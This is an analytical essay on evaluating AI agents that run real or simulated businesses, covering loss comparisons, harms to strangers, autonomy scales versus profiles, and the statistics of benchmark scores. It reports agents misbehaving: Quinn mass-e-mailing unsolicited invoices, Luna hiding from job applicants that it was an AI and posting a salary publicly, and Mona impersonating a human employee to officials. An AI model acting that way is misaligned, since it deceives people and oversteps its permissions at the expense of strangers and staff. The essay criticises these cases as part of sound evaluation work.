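The average loss was about $89 for OpenAI's agents, $203 for Anthropic's and $256 for Google's. SnipVote identifies OpenAI's model as GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's as Claude Fable 5.2. It also describes Claude as the only model with any revenue. That is hard to reconcile with the sale Andon Labs lists for Google's ClearLoad, so SnipVote's other details may also be unreliable.

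OpenAI's model ranks first if the ranking is based on profit, even though it made no sales. SnipVote says the model's losses were small because it avoided advertising, but an agent that did nothing would have lost even less.

Claude's agents took more risks. SnipVote puts their total revenue at $698, or about $63 per sale. Since they lost $1,013, they must have spent about $1,711, nearly four times as much as OpenAI's agents, and earned back 41 cents of each dollar spent. An investor might reasonably prefer even this bad result to a smaller loss with no customers.

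The listed losses probably exclude the cost of inference. Exhibit Volume lost only $18 in 77 hours, whereas each agent in the Bottleneck Labs trial used about $400 of inference on average in 72 hours. If the agents running these 15 businesses used as much, the combined loss would rise from $2,742 to about $8,700. The ranking could also change, because the models may differ in price and in how many tokens they use.

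### What simulated customers leave out

Real trials can expose problems that a simulation's designers wouldn't think to include. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that they would explode. It missed its main wholesaler's ordering deadline five times and had to buy emergency supplies through a delivery service. One delivery came at five in the morning, and a barista had to come in on his day off to receive it. A simulation could easily include late orders, but it would probably measure only their financial cost and leave out the disruption to staff.

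The payment system is another difficulty. A simulated purchase usually succeeds if the agent has enough money, but banks and shops may refuse a real one. Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* describes a test in which the advertising agency Dentsu gave shopping agents from Meta and OpenAI a credit card. The agents made 22 purchases totaling $1,845.64. The bank flagged four transactions as possible fraud, and Dentsu's staff had to clear them by hand before the test could continue. One retailer blocked all 158 of the agents' requests to view its site, and another let through only three of nearly 150.

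A low score in such conditions can reflect how shops treat AI agents as much as the agents' ability. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can buy running shoes today should count blocked requests as failures. A developer comparing two models' judgement would do better to report blocked requests separately, particularly if a shop blocks one agent more often than the other.

Real businesses also have employees, and the balance doesn't measure their experience. Luna's staff found it a lenient manager, and it let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. But it also posted an employee's salary in a public channel of the workplace chat and sent staff messages late at night and at weekends. Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless the employees paid attention to it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports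 that in August Luna dismissed someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had itself written a policy on lateness, but had forgotten it and needed a reminder.

Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, welcomes Luna's kindness to its staff but has pointed out that more ruthless models made larger profits in tests. A benchmark that scored only profit would therefore favour ruthless models.

### One shop cannot start again

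The main drawback of this realism is that nobody can repeat the test exactly, because there is only one Andon Market. Its founders plan to keep it open for the full three years and try new models as developers release them, so each new model will start with the stock, reputation and employees left by the previous one. If sales rise after a change of model, the new model may be better at the job, or the rise may be due to Christmas shopping.

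Agents that run at the same time trade in the same season, so the businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench are fairer to compare than successive managers of one shop, especially if they all had the same 77 hours. But a name like Santa Picked Up suggests a product that sells mainly before Christmas. A model that had the same idea in July would probably do worse, so new entrants can't simply be added to the December table. The organisers would have to rerun the old models alongside the new ones.

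The agents' markets also differed, because each agent chose its own business. This is partly intentional, since choosing a good business is one of the skills being tested, but it makes failures harder to explain. A business with no sales may have had a bad idea, a bad website or too few visitors, and nobody can tell which because the business can't be rerun with one thing changed.

More runs would reduce the effect of luck, but they cost money and can multiply the harm. If the 315 runs on Vending-Bench 2's leaderboard were done with real money, at the Bottleneck Labs trial's average cost and e-mail rate, they would cost over $140,000 and send strangers about 126,000 messages.

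Publicity is another condition that organisers can't hold constant. People visit an AI-run café because they have read about it, and some try to make the agent fail. If there were a hundred such cafés, each would attract far less curiosity. The first trial of a new kind of business may therefore overestimate both demand and how often customers try to manipulate the agent.

### When strangers pay for the test

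The $300 budgets in the Bottleneck Labs trial capped each agent's losses but not the amount it could demand from other people. Quinn sent invoices totaling 41 times its starting money. A principal who has capped an agent's spending may therefore think the risk is small, even though most of it falls on strangers.

Bottleneck Labs voided all the invoices and disabled the e-mail accounts. It reported no revenue from customers, so nobody seems to have lost money by paying. But people still had to read the messages, work out whether they owed anything and complain. If each of the 2,797 e-mails took half a minute of someone's time, the recipients lost about 23 hours in total, which the trial's accounts don't include.

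The complaints also alerted Bottleneck Labs to the spam, and it stopped Quinn. Strangers were therefore doing part of the monitoring without having agreed to it. A responsible trial needs someone who watches outgoing messages and charges as they happen and can stop the run. The organisers should decide in advance what will make them stop a run, and they should report any run they stop. Otherwise an agent stopped after one day of bad behaviour might look cheaper than one that worked honestly for three days.

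Consent is easiest to get from people who have a continuing relationship with the business. Andon Labs formally employs the staff at Andon Market and guarantees their pay whether or not Luna succeeds. But according to Observer, Luna did not always tell applicants in phone interviews that it was an AI, and explained to an Andon Labs employee that disclosing it would probably deter good candidates. Applicants needed to know for the same reason, because someone who would refuse to work for an AI can't make that choice if they find out only after the interview.

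Mona caused a similar problem for officials in Stockholm. When it applied for an alcohol licence, it impersonated an Andon Labs employee because it believed officials would prioritise a human. The officials had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and Mona had no right to use the employee's name. Organisers should have a named person sign such applications, or at least require the agent to identify itself.

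Nobody can ask the whole public for consent before opening a shop, and ordinary advertisements don't require it, but unsolicited e-mails and invoices need stricter rules. An agent could reply freely to anyone who writes to it but need approval before contacting a new group of people. The payment account could block invoices to customers who haven't placed an order. Every message should state that an AI wrote it and give the address of a person who can deal with complaints.

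These rules make the trial less informative about what an agent would do without them, but designers can test the same temptations in a simulation.

The agent should not be able to spend money that may be needed for refunds. Suppose an agent with $1,000 takes $600 in orders and spends all $1,600 on advertising before its run ends. Its customers have paid for goods that nobody will deliver, and the agent has no money left to refund them. The organisers should keep the $600 in a separate account until the orders are complete, and count it as revenue only then. They also need to stay available after the deadline to fill outstanding orders and handle complaints.

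Even a full refund may not make up for a failed order. A customer who buys funeral programmes, for example, needs them in time for the funeral. If a failure would cause that kind of harm, the organisers should either have a person ready to complete the order or exclude the business from the trial.

### Copying a live business

A simulation based on what happens in a real business can keep some of the realism without involving strangers. Andon Labs loosely took this approach with Vending-Bench 2, and its founders also want to use what they learn from Andon Market to improve benchmarks.

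A more exact approach would be to copy a live business at a particular moment. The designers would save its bank balance, stock, prices, unanswered e-mails and staff schedule, and give identical copies to several models. Each model could take over the business five times, starting from the same Monday morning. Simulated customers and suppliers would respond to the copies, while the live business carried on.

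The copied records would be real, but the customers' reactions would still have to come from a model of demand. For example, records of Luna's atomic bomb history selling at $48 don't show how many people would buy the book at $25, and the simulator needs that number if another agent cuts the price. The live shop could help by charging $48 in some weeks and $25 in others, although it would take quite a few weeks to get a clear result for a book that sells slowly.

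The designers could check the copy by building it from the shop's records for April to July, replaying Luna's actual decisions for August and comparing the simulated sales with the real ones. If the real shop took $4,000 that month and the copy took $9,000, nobody should trust the copy to rank other managers. A close match would be encouraging, but it would mainly show that the copy works for decisions like Luna's. If another agent turned the boutique into a repair shop, the copy would have no comparable records to draw on.

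Copying a shop also raises a privacy question, since its records include messages from employees and customers. Replacing the names may not be enough when the shop has only two or three employees and newspapers have interviewed some of them. The news coverage could also distort the results, because a model trained on it may recognise Andon Market and draw on reports that its books were overpriced. The designers would therefore have to disguise the shop or copy a less famous one.

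## Reporting autonomy as one number or as a profile

In the trials with real money, people did very different amounts of the work. Andon Labs helped Luna with its lease and stepped in over labour law, while Saul received little more than a repeated message to continue. This makes a profit or loss hard to interpret unless the benchmark also reports how independently the agent worked. It can do so with an autonomy scale, which is a single ordered set of levels or a single number, or with an autonomy profile, which gives a separate rating for each function the agent performs independently.

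### Why one scale is attractive

A buyer comparing twenty agents can quickly sort them by level. An insurer could charge more to cover agents above a certain level, and a regulator could require the owners of those agents to keep detailed logs. Anyone can also understand progress reported on a scale, such as the best agent moving from level 2 to level 4 in a year.

The usual precedent is SAE J3016, a standard for cars from the engineering association SAE International. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from none at level 0 to full automation at level 5. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for classifying a company's own AI agents by risk, cites J3016 as an example of how levels can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice where safety is critical. Such scales go back to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised ten levels of automation for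 the remote control of undersea equipment.

AI agents may need a common label even more than cars do, because people disagree about what an agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that OpenAI's definition emphasises independent work on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasises a model's control over its own process and tools. They also describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and others hesitated to give it instructions because they were unsure how far it would go. An autonomy level printed on the product might have helped these users if they had known what the levels meant.

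### Levels, an index and a frontier

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. The shop examples here are invented.

| Level | User's role | Example in a shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who directs the work | The owner sets prices and asks the agent for suggestions |
| 2 | Collaborator, who shares the planning and the work | The agent orders stock while the owner negotiates with suppliers |
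| 3 | Consultant, whom the agent asks for advice | The agent draws up an order and asks for the owner's views |
| 4 | Approver, who authorises certain risky steps | The owner approves payments above $100 |
| 5 | Observer, who can only watch | The owner reads the accounts |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its ability. In their example, an agent is assigned a report on the economic effects of generative AI, and its model, tools and assignment stay the same at each level. At level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 3, the agent plans the research and the user comments on it.

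These levels are useful for organising supervision, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts them, with stricter controls at higher levels. Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body certify an agent's level. But the levels don't show whether agents are getting better at their work. All the models on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard work without help, which puts them at level 5, yet the top model's average balance is about twice the tenth-place model's.

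The Autonomous AI Scale, which Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, published that November, combines independence and ability. It rates an agent from 0 to 1 on ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, tool use, self-revision, coordination, physical action, accuracy of beliefs about the world, and economic throughput. It then combines them in a weighted geometric mean:

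index = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/W)

where each x is a rating, each w is its weight and W is the sum of the weights. Most axes have a weight of 1, but self-revision has 1.5 and physical action 0.5. For agents that are purely software, Chojecki sets the weight of physical action to zero and gives more weight to planning, memory and tool use.

Chojecki chose a geometric mean because it penalises lopsided agents, but a single zero makes the whole index zero. Level 1 of the scale, which covers ordinary language-model agents, specifies a self-revision rating of 0, so every agent at that level has an index of 0, however well it plans or uses tools. Chojecki measures each axis from a baseline, such as a well-tuned language-model agent, so a useful agent that only matches the baseline also gets 0 on that axis.

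The autonomy axis can reward unwanted actions, because it counts how many actions an agent takes without interruption, up to a cap, and averages this over the tasks. With a cap of 50, Quinn's 50 unsolicited invoices would have earned the full score if nobody had interrupted it. The economic axis usefully measures tasks completed per dollar at a required quality, but an agent can score well on it and still fail the break-even condition if nobody pays for those tasks.

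Chojecki assigns levels using the index, minimum scores on most of the axes, and tests of whether the agent improves itself. Level 3, for example, requires at least 0.75 for autonomy and 0.7 for planning. These minimums are more useful to a buyer than the index, but the paper's experiments are synthetic and don't show how well real agents would do.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define autonomy as the most complex work an agent can reliably complete alone:

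autonomy = max {k : SR(k) ≥ H}

Here k is a task's complexity, measured by counting the smallest meaningful steps in the workflow. SR(k) is the agent's success rate at that complexity, and H is the success rate the user requires. Suppose an agent completes 90% of one-step tasks, 85% of three-step tasks, 81% of five-step tasks and less than 80% of longer tasks. A user who requires 80% would rate its autonomy at 5.

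The choice of H can reverse a ranking. Another agent might complete 99% of one-step tasks, 97% of three-step tasks and 78% of five-step tasks. If the required completion rate is 80%, it rates 3, below its competitor's 5. At 95% it still rates 3, but the competitor no longer qualifies at any level. A principal who trusts an agent with payments would probably prefer the one that is more reliable at short tasks.

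Wang and colleagues collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and used a sample of 10,288 to compare them with the work people do in the United States. Their autonomy measurements rely on the available records of agents' actions on these benchmarks, which cover some kinds of work much better than others. Outside computing, business and office work, few or no tasks had more than six steps, so a low rating there may only reflect a lack of difficult tests. Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples, although 88% of managers' work is digital, which is a serious gap for anyone rating an agent that manages a shop.

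In practice, Wang and colleagues also avoid relying on a single number by drawing separate curves for different domains and skills. They advise users to check the relevant curve before delegating a task. An ordered scale is easier to justify when it covers one task, as MLCommons's ladder does, because there is less to average.

### Eight functions and six gates

In *Governing AI Economic Agency* (2026), Donnat objects to rating an economic agent's autonomy with one number and divides autonomy into eight functions. The table summarises her examples of low and high autonomy and gives her ratings for a hypothetical trading agent, with an invented second agent for comparison.

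| Function | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Trading agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | A person supplies the data | The agent searches the internet and chooses its sources | High | Low |
| Modelling | The agent waits for a person to verify a signal | It infers from an ambiguous post that a firm is insolvent | High | Low |
| Planning | It follows a script | It works out a plan for making a profit | High | Moderate |
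| Decision-making | It refers trade-offs to a person | It commits money without approval | Moderate | Moderate |
| Execution | It drafts an e-mail and a person sends it | It trades and sends e-mails until the task is complete | Moderate | High |
| Orchestration | It works alone in a fixed workflow | It creates and manages other agents | Low | High |
| Memory | It starts afresh each session | It decides what to record and look up | Moderate | Moderate |
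| Learning | Only its developers can change it | It adjusts its behaviour as results come in | Low | High |

If low counts as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, both agents score 17 out of 24. The trading agent analyses the market independently but trades within limits its principal sets. Most principals would worry more about the second agent, which understands much less of what is going on but can act freely, create more agents and change its own behaviour.

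The idea of rating functions separately is much older than AI agents. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Their model has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It refined the original ten-level scale, which Sheridan had helped to create. Donnat's perception, modelling, decision-making and execution correspond closely to the four stages. Orchestration, memory and learning matter more for AI agents than for most of the machines engineers were automating in 2000.

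Donnat also argues that the risk depends on what the agent can reach. She describes six gates between AI agents and the human economy:

- legal interfaces, which determine whether an agent's commitments are binding and who is liable for them
- financial infrastructure, such as bank accounts, payment systems and credit
- digital infrastructure, such as websites, e-mail and data services
- physical infrastructure, such as deliveries and robots
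- access to scarce resources, chiefly computing power and energy
- the labour market, where agents may offer their services and compete with people for work

Donnat's trading agent shows how risk can grow while the agent stays the same. Its managers first remove its position limits and allow it to trade derivatives. The firm could then lose far more money than before, but Donnat thinks the wider financial system is still protected because a person has to sign for the firm's derivative positions. Then the law changes to let automated entities make binding commitments, and clearing houses start to accept orders directly from agents. The agent can now take on obligations faster than people can check them, although its model and instructions haven't changed since the first step.

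The gates also allow more precise rules. For example, Donnat suggests that agents able to create or coordinate other agents should need a human's authorisation to use credit or stock markets, but should still be able to make ordinary payments. A regulator couldn't base that rule on an overall autonomy level, because two agents at the same level may differ in whether they can create or coordinate other agents.

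Donnat offers a framework with thought experiments and has not rated any real agents. She doesn't say how to measure "low", "moderate" and "high", and acknowledges that turning them into verifiable conditions is an open problem. There is also no agreement on what a profile should include. Lassiter and Bent organise their survey around five dimensions, including autonomy, and Chojecki uses ten. Anyone who publishes a benchmark profile would have to justify the choice of functions, just as anyone who publishes an index has to justify its weights.

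### How the average picks the winner

Suppose a benchmark rates two agents from 0 to 1 on planning and execution. Agent A scores 0.9 on planning and 0.1 on execution, and agent B scores 0.45 on both.

| Method | Agent A | Agent B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.50 | (0.45 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.45 | A |
| Geometric mean | √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.30 | √(0.45 × 0.45) = 0.45 | B |

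The arithmetic mean lets strong planning make up for weak execution, while the geometric mean mostly does not. The appropriate mean depends on the agent's job. Agent A might make a good adviser to a shopkeeper who does the buying, but would be a poor choice for running the shop alone.

Changing the weights can also reverse the result. Under a weighted arithmetic mean, A ranks first when planning has more than about 44% of the weight. Under a weighted geometric mean, the threshold is about 68%. If planning had 60% of the weight, the two methods would therefore produce different winners.

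Even the arithmetic mean can rank two agents differently when their ratings are rescaled in a way that preserves their order. If the ratings show only that 0.9 is better than 0.45, and not how much better, their square roots would describe the agents equally well. A would then have about 0.95 and 0.32, with a mean of 0.63, and B would have 0.67 for both functions, so B would now rank first. An average is only meaningful if the distances between the ratings are meaningful, which would be hard to show for labels like "moderate".

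A profile avoids these choices, but it gives only a partial order. One agent ranks above another if it rates at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. An agent with 0.5 for both functions ranks above B, but neither can be ranked against A. The more functions there are, the more often two agents can't be ranked. If the ratings for eight functions were independent, with no ties, the chance that one of two randomly chosen agents rated higher on all eight would be 2 × (1/2)^8, or less than 1%.

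When neither of two agents is better at every function, their profiles don't give an overall ranking. This makes it hard to publish a league table, but it is often the accurate result, and a buyer has to decide which functions matter. A higher autonomy rating is also not always better. A developer may be proud of an agent that can create other agents, while an insurer may want to charge more to cover it.

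### Ability, permission and supervision

Three shop agents might all go a month without making a payment above $100. The first can't arrange larger purchases. The second can, but its principal has forbidden them. The third is allowed to propose them, but its supervisor has refused every request. Their payment records look the same, but lifting the ban would affect only the second agent, and a more lenient supervisor would affect only the third.

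A report on autonomy should separate what an agent can do, what it is permitted to do and how much supervision it receives. In existing scales, Wang and colleagues measure ability, and Feng and colleagues mostly describe supervision. Chojecki's autonomy axis mixes ability with supervision, because a rule that requires approval interrupts the agent and can lower its rating even if every action it proposed was correct.

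Donnat's profile also has this problem. She rates the trading agent's execution as moderate partly because its principal limits its positions, which is a matter of permission. Her example of low autonomy in decision-making is an agent that refers a dilemma to a person, which is a matter of supervision. An agent that starts each session without memory may lack the ability to remember. Each function in a profile therefore needs more than one entry.

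Donnat separates these elements better by distinguishing what an agent could do in principle, what its tools and the gates make practicable, and what its principal and the rules authorise. An enforced limit makes an action impracticable, while a respected limit only withholds authorisation.

Her formula, however, places the agent's actual actions entirely inside the authorised ones:

actual actions ⊆ practicable actions ∩ authorised actions

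If the formula always held, agents would never commit violations. Donnat says that agents can act outside the norms, so the formula is best read as describing how an agent should behave. A benchmark needs to record the actions that agents took that were practicable but not authorised.

Ability, permission and supervision also require different evidence. Organisers can measure ability by giving the agent full access in a simulation and recording what it achieves. The written mandate and the settings of the agent's accounts and tools show what it is permitted to do. For supervision, the organisers can log how many decisions a person reviewed, how many that person refused and how many hours the work took. The organisers should also log any help that the agent did not request.

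### Would one number do if the ratings rise together?

A defender of the single scale could reply that this detail matters only if an agent's ratings differ across abilities. If agents that plan well also execute, remember and learn well, one number contains nearly all the information, and cases like agent A are very rare.

Researchers test claims of this kind with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying variables that could explain why scores rise and fall together. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two opposite models for AI benchmarks. In one, each benchmark measures a separate ability, uncorrelated with the others. In the other, a single general ability explains everything the scores have in common.

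Evidence from language models gives fairly good support for reporting a single number. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the total variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the share at 90% for a set of five benchmarks. But it also found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a test of writing code, and MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge. Two tests can therefore be almost uncorrelated even when one factor accounts for most of the variance.

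The general factor may also be getting weaker. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes Krakauer's analysis of 39 models and 14 benchmarks. One component accounted for as much as 92% of the variance until early 2024, but its share fell to about 64% as models that specialise in reasoning appeared. Gains in reasoning came with losses in execution. If the same trade-off appeared between planning and execution in a shop, agents like A would become more common.

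Other studies have found more than one factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews an early analysis with three factors and a later one with two, although one of the two affected every benchmark.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most relevant study because it includes four economic benchmarks, one of which is GDPval. Zhu analysed 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu set in advance.

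A second test partly contradicted this. Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of their scores explained 77.1% of the variance and three factors explained 80.8%, so the average lost some useful information. The difference is small, and the average did better than the factors under another family of prediction methods, although those methods predicted the economic scores less well overall.

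Benchmarks also agree partly because newer models tend to do better at everything. When Zhu adjusted for release dates, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the estimate is uncertain enough that the true fall could be zero. The adjusted figure is the relevant one for buyers, because they usually choose between agents on sale at the same time.

These studies don't settle the question for autonomy profiles, because they compare benchmark scores and none of them rates agents on functions such as decision-making or orchestration. They also concern ability, whereas principals choose how much permission and supervision an agent gets. There is no reason to expect more capable agents to get more permission or less supervision. A cautious principal may supervise a very capable agent more closely because it can do more damage.

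Strong correlations would still leave exceptions. In Zhu's data, the average correlation between two benchmarks is 0.79. If planning and execution were correlated that strongly, the errors in predicting agents' execution ratings from their planning ratings would still have a standard deviation about 61% as large as that of the execution ratings themselves (√(1 − 0.79²) ≈ 0.61). Such predictions may be acceptable for tracking progress across hundreds of agents, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether to give a particular agent access to a bank account.

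A proper test would probably need several hundred agents, since Zhu considers 96 configurations a small sample for detecting separate factors. The agents should combine different models with different harnesses, because a harness can give a model better memory without improving its decisions. Researchers would rate each function with its own set of tasks, repeat the runs, and compare agents released at about the same time. They would also have to run some agents under several sets of permissions and levels of supervision.

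They could then check whether a single factor predicts an agent's rating on a function they had left out. More importantly, they could compare how well the single number and the full profile predict violations and losses in new runs. If the profile predicted them no better, most buyers could ignore it. If it did clearly better, the single number would be leaving out information about risks that cost principals money.

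### A report with minimums

Until someone collects such data, the safest approach is to publish the profile and set a minimum for each function. This keeps the most useful part of Chojecki's scale and drops the average. The following report is for an invented agent that a bookshop wants to use for twelve weeks with a $10,000 budget. Each result is the share of 200 test situations that the agent handled correctly.

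| Function | Result | Minimum | Permission | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 94% | 85% | Sales records and public websites | None |
| Modelling | 88% | 80% | Sales forecasts | Weekly review |
| Planning | 91% | 80% | Plans for up to twelve weeks | Weekly review |
| Decision-making | 72% | 85% | Choice of stock and prices | Occasional checks |
| Execution | 93% | 90% | Payments up to $100, no contracts | Daily check of payments |
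| Orchestration | 58% | 80% | Not permitted | Software blocks it |
| Memory | 90% | 80% | Business records only | Monthly check |
| Learning | 40% | 80% | Not permitted | Software blocks it |

The minimums apply only to the functions that the agent performs on its own, so its poor results for orchestration and learning don't disqualify it. Across the other six functions, it averages 88%, and the minimums average about 83%. The agent looks good enough on average, but it falls well short of the minimum for decision-making.

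The execution score is also uncertain. With 200 situations, a score of 93% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 89% to 96%, so the agent's true rate could be below the minimum. With 800 situations, the same score would have a lower bound of about 91%. A benchmark should count a minimum as met only when the whole interval is above it, because otherwise an agent near the minimum could pass by luck.

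The bookshop could still use the agent if a person approved every order and price change. The agent would no longer make those decisions, so that minimum wouldn't matter. The report would need a new entry for supervision, and the person's hours would count as an operating cost. If approvals took ten hours a week, the owner might prefer an agent that had a lower average but made better decisions.

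A second part of the report should describe the gates. Here, the agent can use a payment card but has no access to credit, and the shop's owner signs all contracts. The agent may write to existing suppliers and customers, but not to strangers. It has a fixed allowance for model calls, relies on the staff for physical work, and may not hire anyone or sell its services elsewhere.

Operating cost also belongs in the report, as does fairness if the agent makes decisions about people. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) treats both as essential for public bodies. The researchers reviewed 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks and found no benchmark that met all their criteria. Some of the biggest gaps were in reporting measures other than performance. A bookshop has fewer legal duties than a government office, but its owner would still need to know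 whether an agent that screened job applicants treated different groups equally.

Somebody still has to choose the minimums, and a bookshop and a bank would choose differently. But an owner who thinks 90% is too low for payments can raise it, which is easier than working out how a weight of 1.25 in an index would affect the risk. For a buyer in a hurry, the report can begin with a one-line summary, such as "Not suitable for unsupervised use in this shop, because decision-making is below the minimum."

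That verdict would hold only for the permissions and access listed in the report. If the card company later offered the agent credit, the agent could lose more than the $10,000 budget, even though its test results would stay the same. The report should therefore include a date and a list of changes that require a new assessment, including those made by banks, payment companies and lawmakers.

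## Checking whether the score can be trusted

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, divide it into two parts. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the scoring reports a success if and only if the agent has completed the task. They based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on these two parts and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

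In a business benchmark, the second link is fairly easy to secure, since anyone can read a bank balance. It is harder to show that making money in the test takes business skill, and not luck, a loophole or a helpful harness. Five checks can help:

| Check | Method | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Run each agent many times under the same conditions | Chance could easily explain the gap between two agents |
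| Human baseline | Give people the same money, time and tools | Experienced traders do no better than beginners |
| Resistance to exploitation | Enter agents that do nothing, guess or cheat | One of them scores well |
| Independence from the harness | Run the same models with other tools and wording | The ranking changes |
| Prediction | Compare the scores with results in real businesses | High scorers do no better there than low scorers |

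### Repeatability, worked by hand

In Make Me a Million-Bench, three developers' models each started five real businesses, so the results are few enough to check with a calculator. The standard deviation measures how far a developer's five results typically lie from their average. Dividing it by √5 gives the standard error, which measures how far that average is likely to be from the developer's average over a very large number of businesses.

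| Developer | Mean loss | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $89.40 | $95.44 | $42.68 |
| Anthropic | $202.60 | $170.95 | $76.45 |
| Google | $256.40 | $73.28 | $32.77 |

OpenAI's agents lost $113.20 less than Anthropic's on average. The standard error of that gap combines the two separate ones:

√(42.68² + 76.45²) = 87.56

The gap is therefore about 1.3 standard errors. If the two models were equal, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in roughly one comparison in four. The gap between OpenAI and Google is $167, or 3.1 standard errors, which would occur by chance in about one comparison in sixty. Anthropic and Google are 0.6 standard errors apart. The trial is decent evidence that OpenAI's agents lose less than Google's, but it doesn't show where Anthropic's rank.

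If the true gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is $113 and the spread stays the same, each developer would need 12 businesses for the gap to equal two standard errors. But luck would still push the measured gap below two standard errors about half the time. For an 80% chance of a clear result, each developer would need about 25 businesses. Inference cost roughly $400 per agent in the Bottleneck Labs trial, so 50 businesses would cost about $20,000 in model calls alone. If the true gap were half as large, the organisers would need four times as many businesses.

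Five runs are also too few to measure the spread reliably. Even if losses followed a bell curve, the true standard deviation for OpenAI could plausibly be anywhere from $57 to $274, and the losses don't look much like a bell curve. One business, Same Day Funeral Programs, accounts for 77% of the variance in Anthropic's results. Without it, Anthropic's mean loss falls to $127.50 and the gap to OpenAI shrinks to $38. There's no good reason to leave it out, though, because its principal did lose the $503.

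A test that uses only the order of the losses is less sensitive to such extremes. Anthropic's business lost more than OpenAI's in 21 of the 25 possible pairings, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time. Two reasonable tests therefore give 24% and 10%, and neither is conclusive. The result for OpenAI and Google is clearer, but adjusting for the three pairs compared raises the probability of getting it by chance from 1.6% to about 5%. The calculation also cannot show whether the order would hold in another season.

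The same arithmetic applies to simulations. Andon Labs puts Claude Opus 5 $245 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench 2, with error margins of $2,094 and $1,181 respectively, so the gap between second and third place is too small to rank them reliably. Leaderboard publishers should state which kind of margin they report, because GPT-6 Astra's $4,333 lead over Opus 5 is 4.1 standard errors if the margins are standard deviations over five runs, but only 1.8 if they are already standard errors.

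Simulations can compare two agents more precisely with the same number of runs by putting both in the same set of markets and comparing their results market by market, so that neither benefits from an easier year. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) similarly uses paired tests to find which tasks an agent starts or stops solving consistently after a change. But Rystrøm and colleagues, drawing on earlier reviews of benchmarks, report that fewer than 20% of studies test whether the differences between systems are statistically significant.

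### Succeeding every time

An average can also hide how often an agent fails. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents for a shop and an airline, introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. If an agent has a 90% chance of success each time and the attempts are independent, its pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A principal who gave that agent four shops would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one fail.

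The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which for the same agent is 99.99%. It suits a programmer who can test four versions of some code and keep the one that works, but a shop owner bears the losses from every failed attempt. The names pass@k and pass^k are easy to confuse. Even *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which studies how pass^k falls as tasks get longer, prints one of τ-bench's pass^8 results as "pass@8".

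That result was for GPT-4o, which completed about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single attempt but had a pass^8 below 25%. If every task had been equally difficult, pass^8 would have been only 2% (0.61⁸). The actual figure was higher because the agent almost always succeeded at some tasks and usually failed at others. The average alone is therefore not enough to calculate pass^k. An agent that always completes nine tasks in ten and never completes the tenth has a pass^4 of 90%, compared with 66% for one that has a 90% chance on each task. The first agent is also easier to use, because its principal can learn which tasks not to give it.

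To estimate pass^k, Yao and colleagues run each task n times, count the successes c, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The estimate is correct on average, but it becomes very erratic when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs, so that its pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, and takes this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent whose true success rate is 80% would satisfy eight users in a row about 17% of the time. With ten runs of one task and k = 8, the formula can only give 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. A benchmark that can afford five runs should therefore report pass^2 and leave pass^5 alone.

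For a business, the designers also have to define success in advance, for example as finishing with more money than it started with and no serious violation. An agent that succeeded in four runs out of five would have a pass^2 of 60%, because both runs succeed in 6 of the 10 possible pairs.

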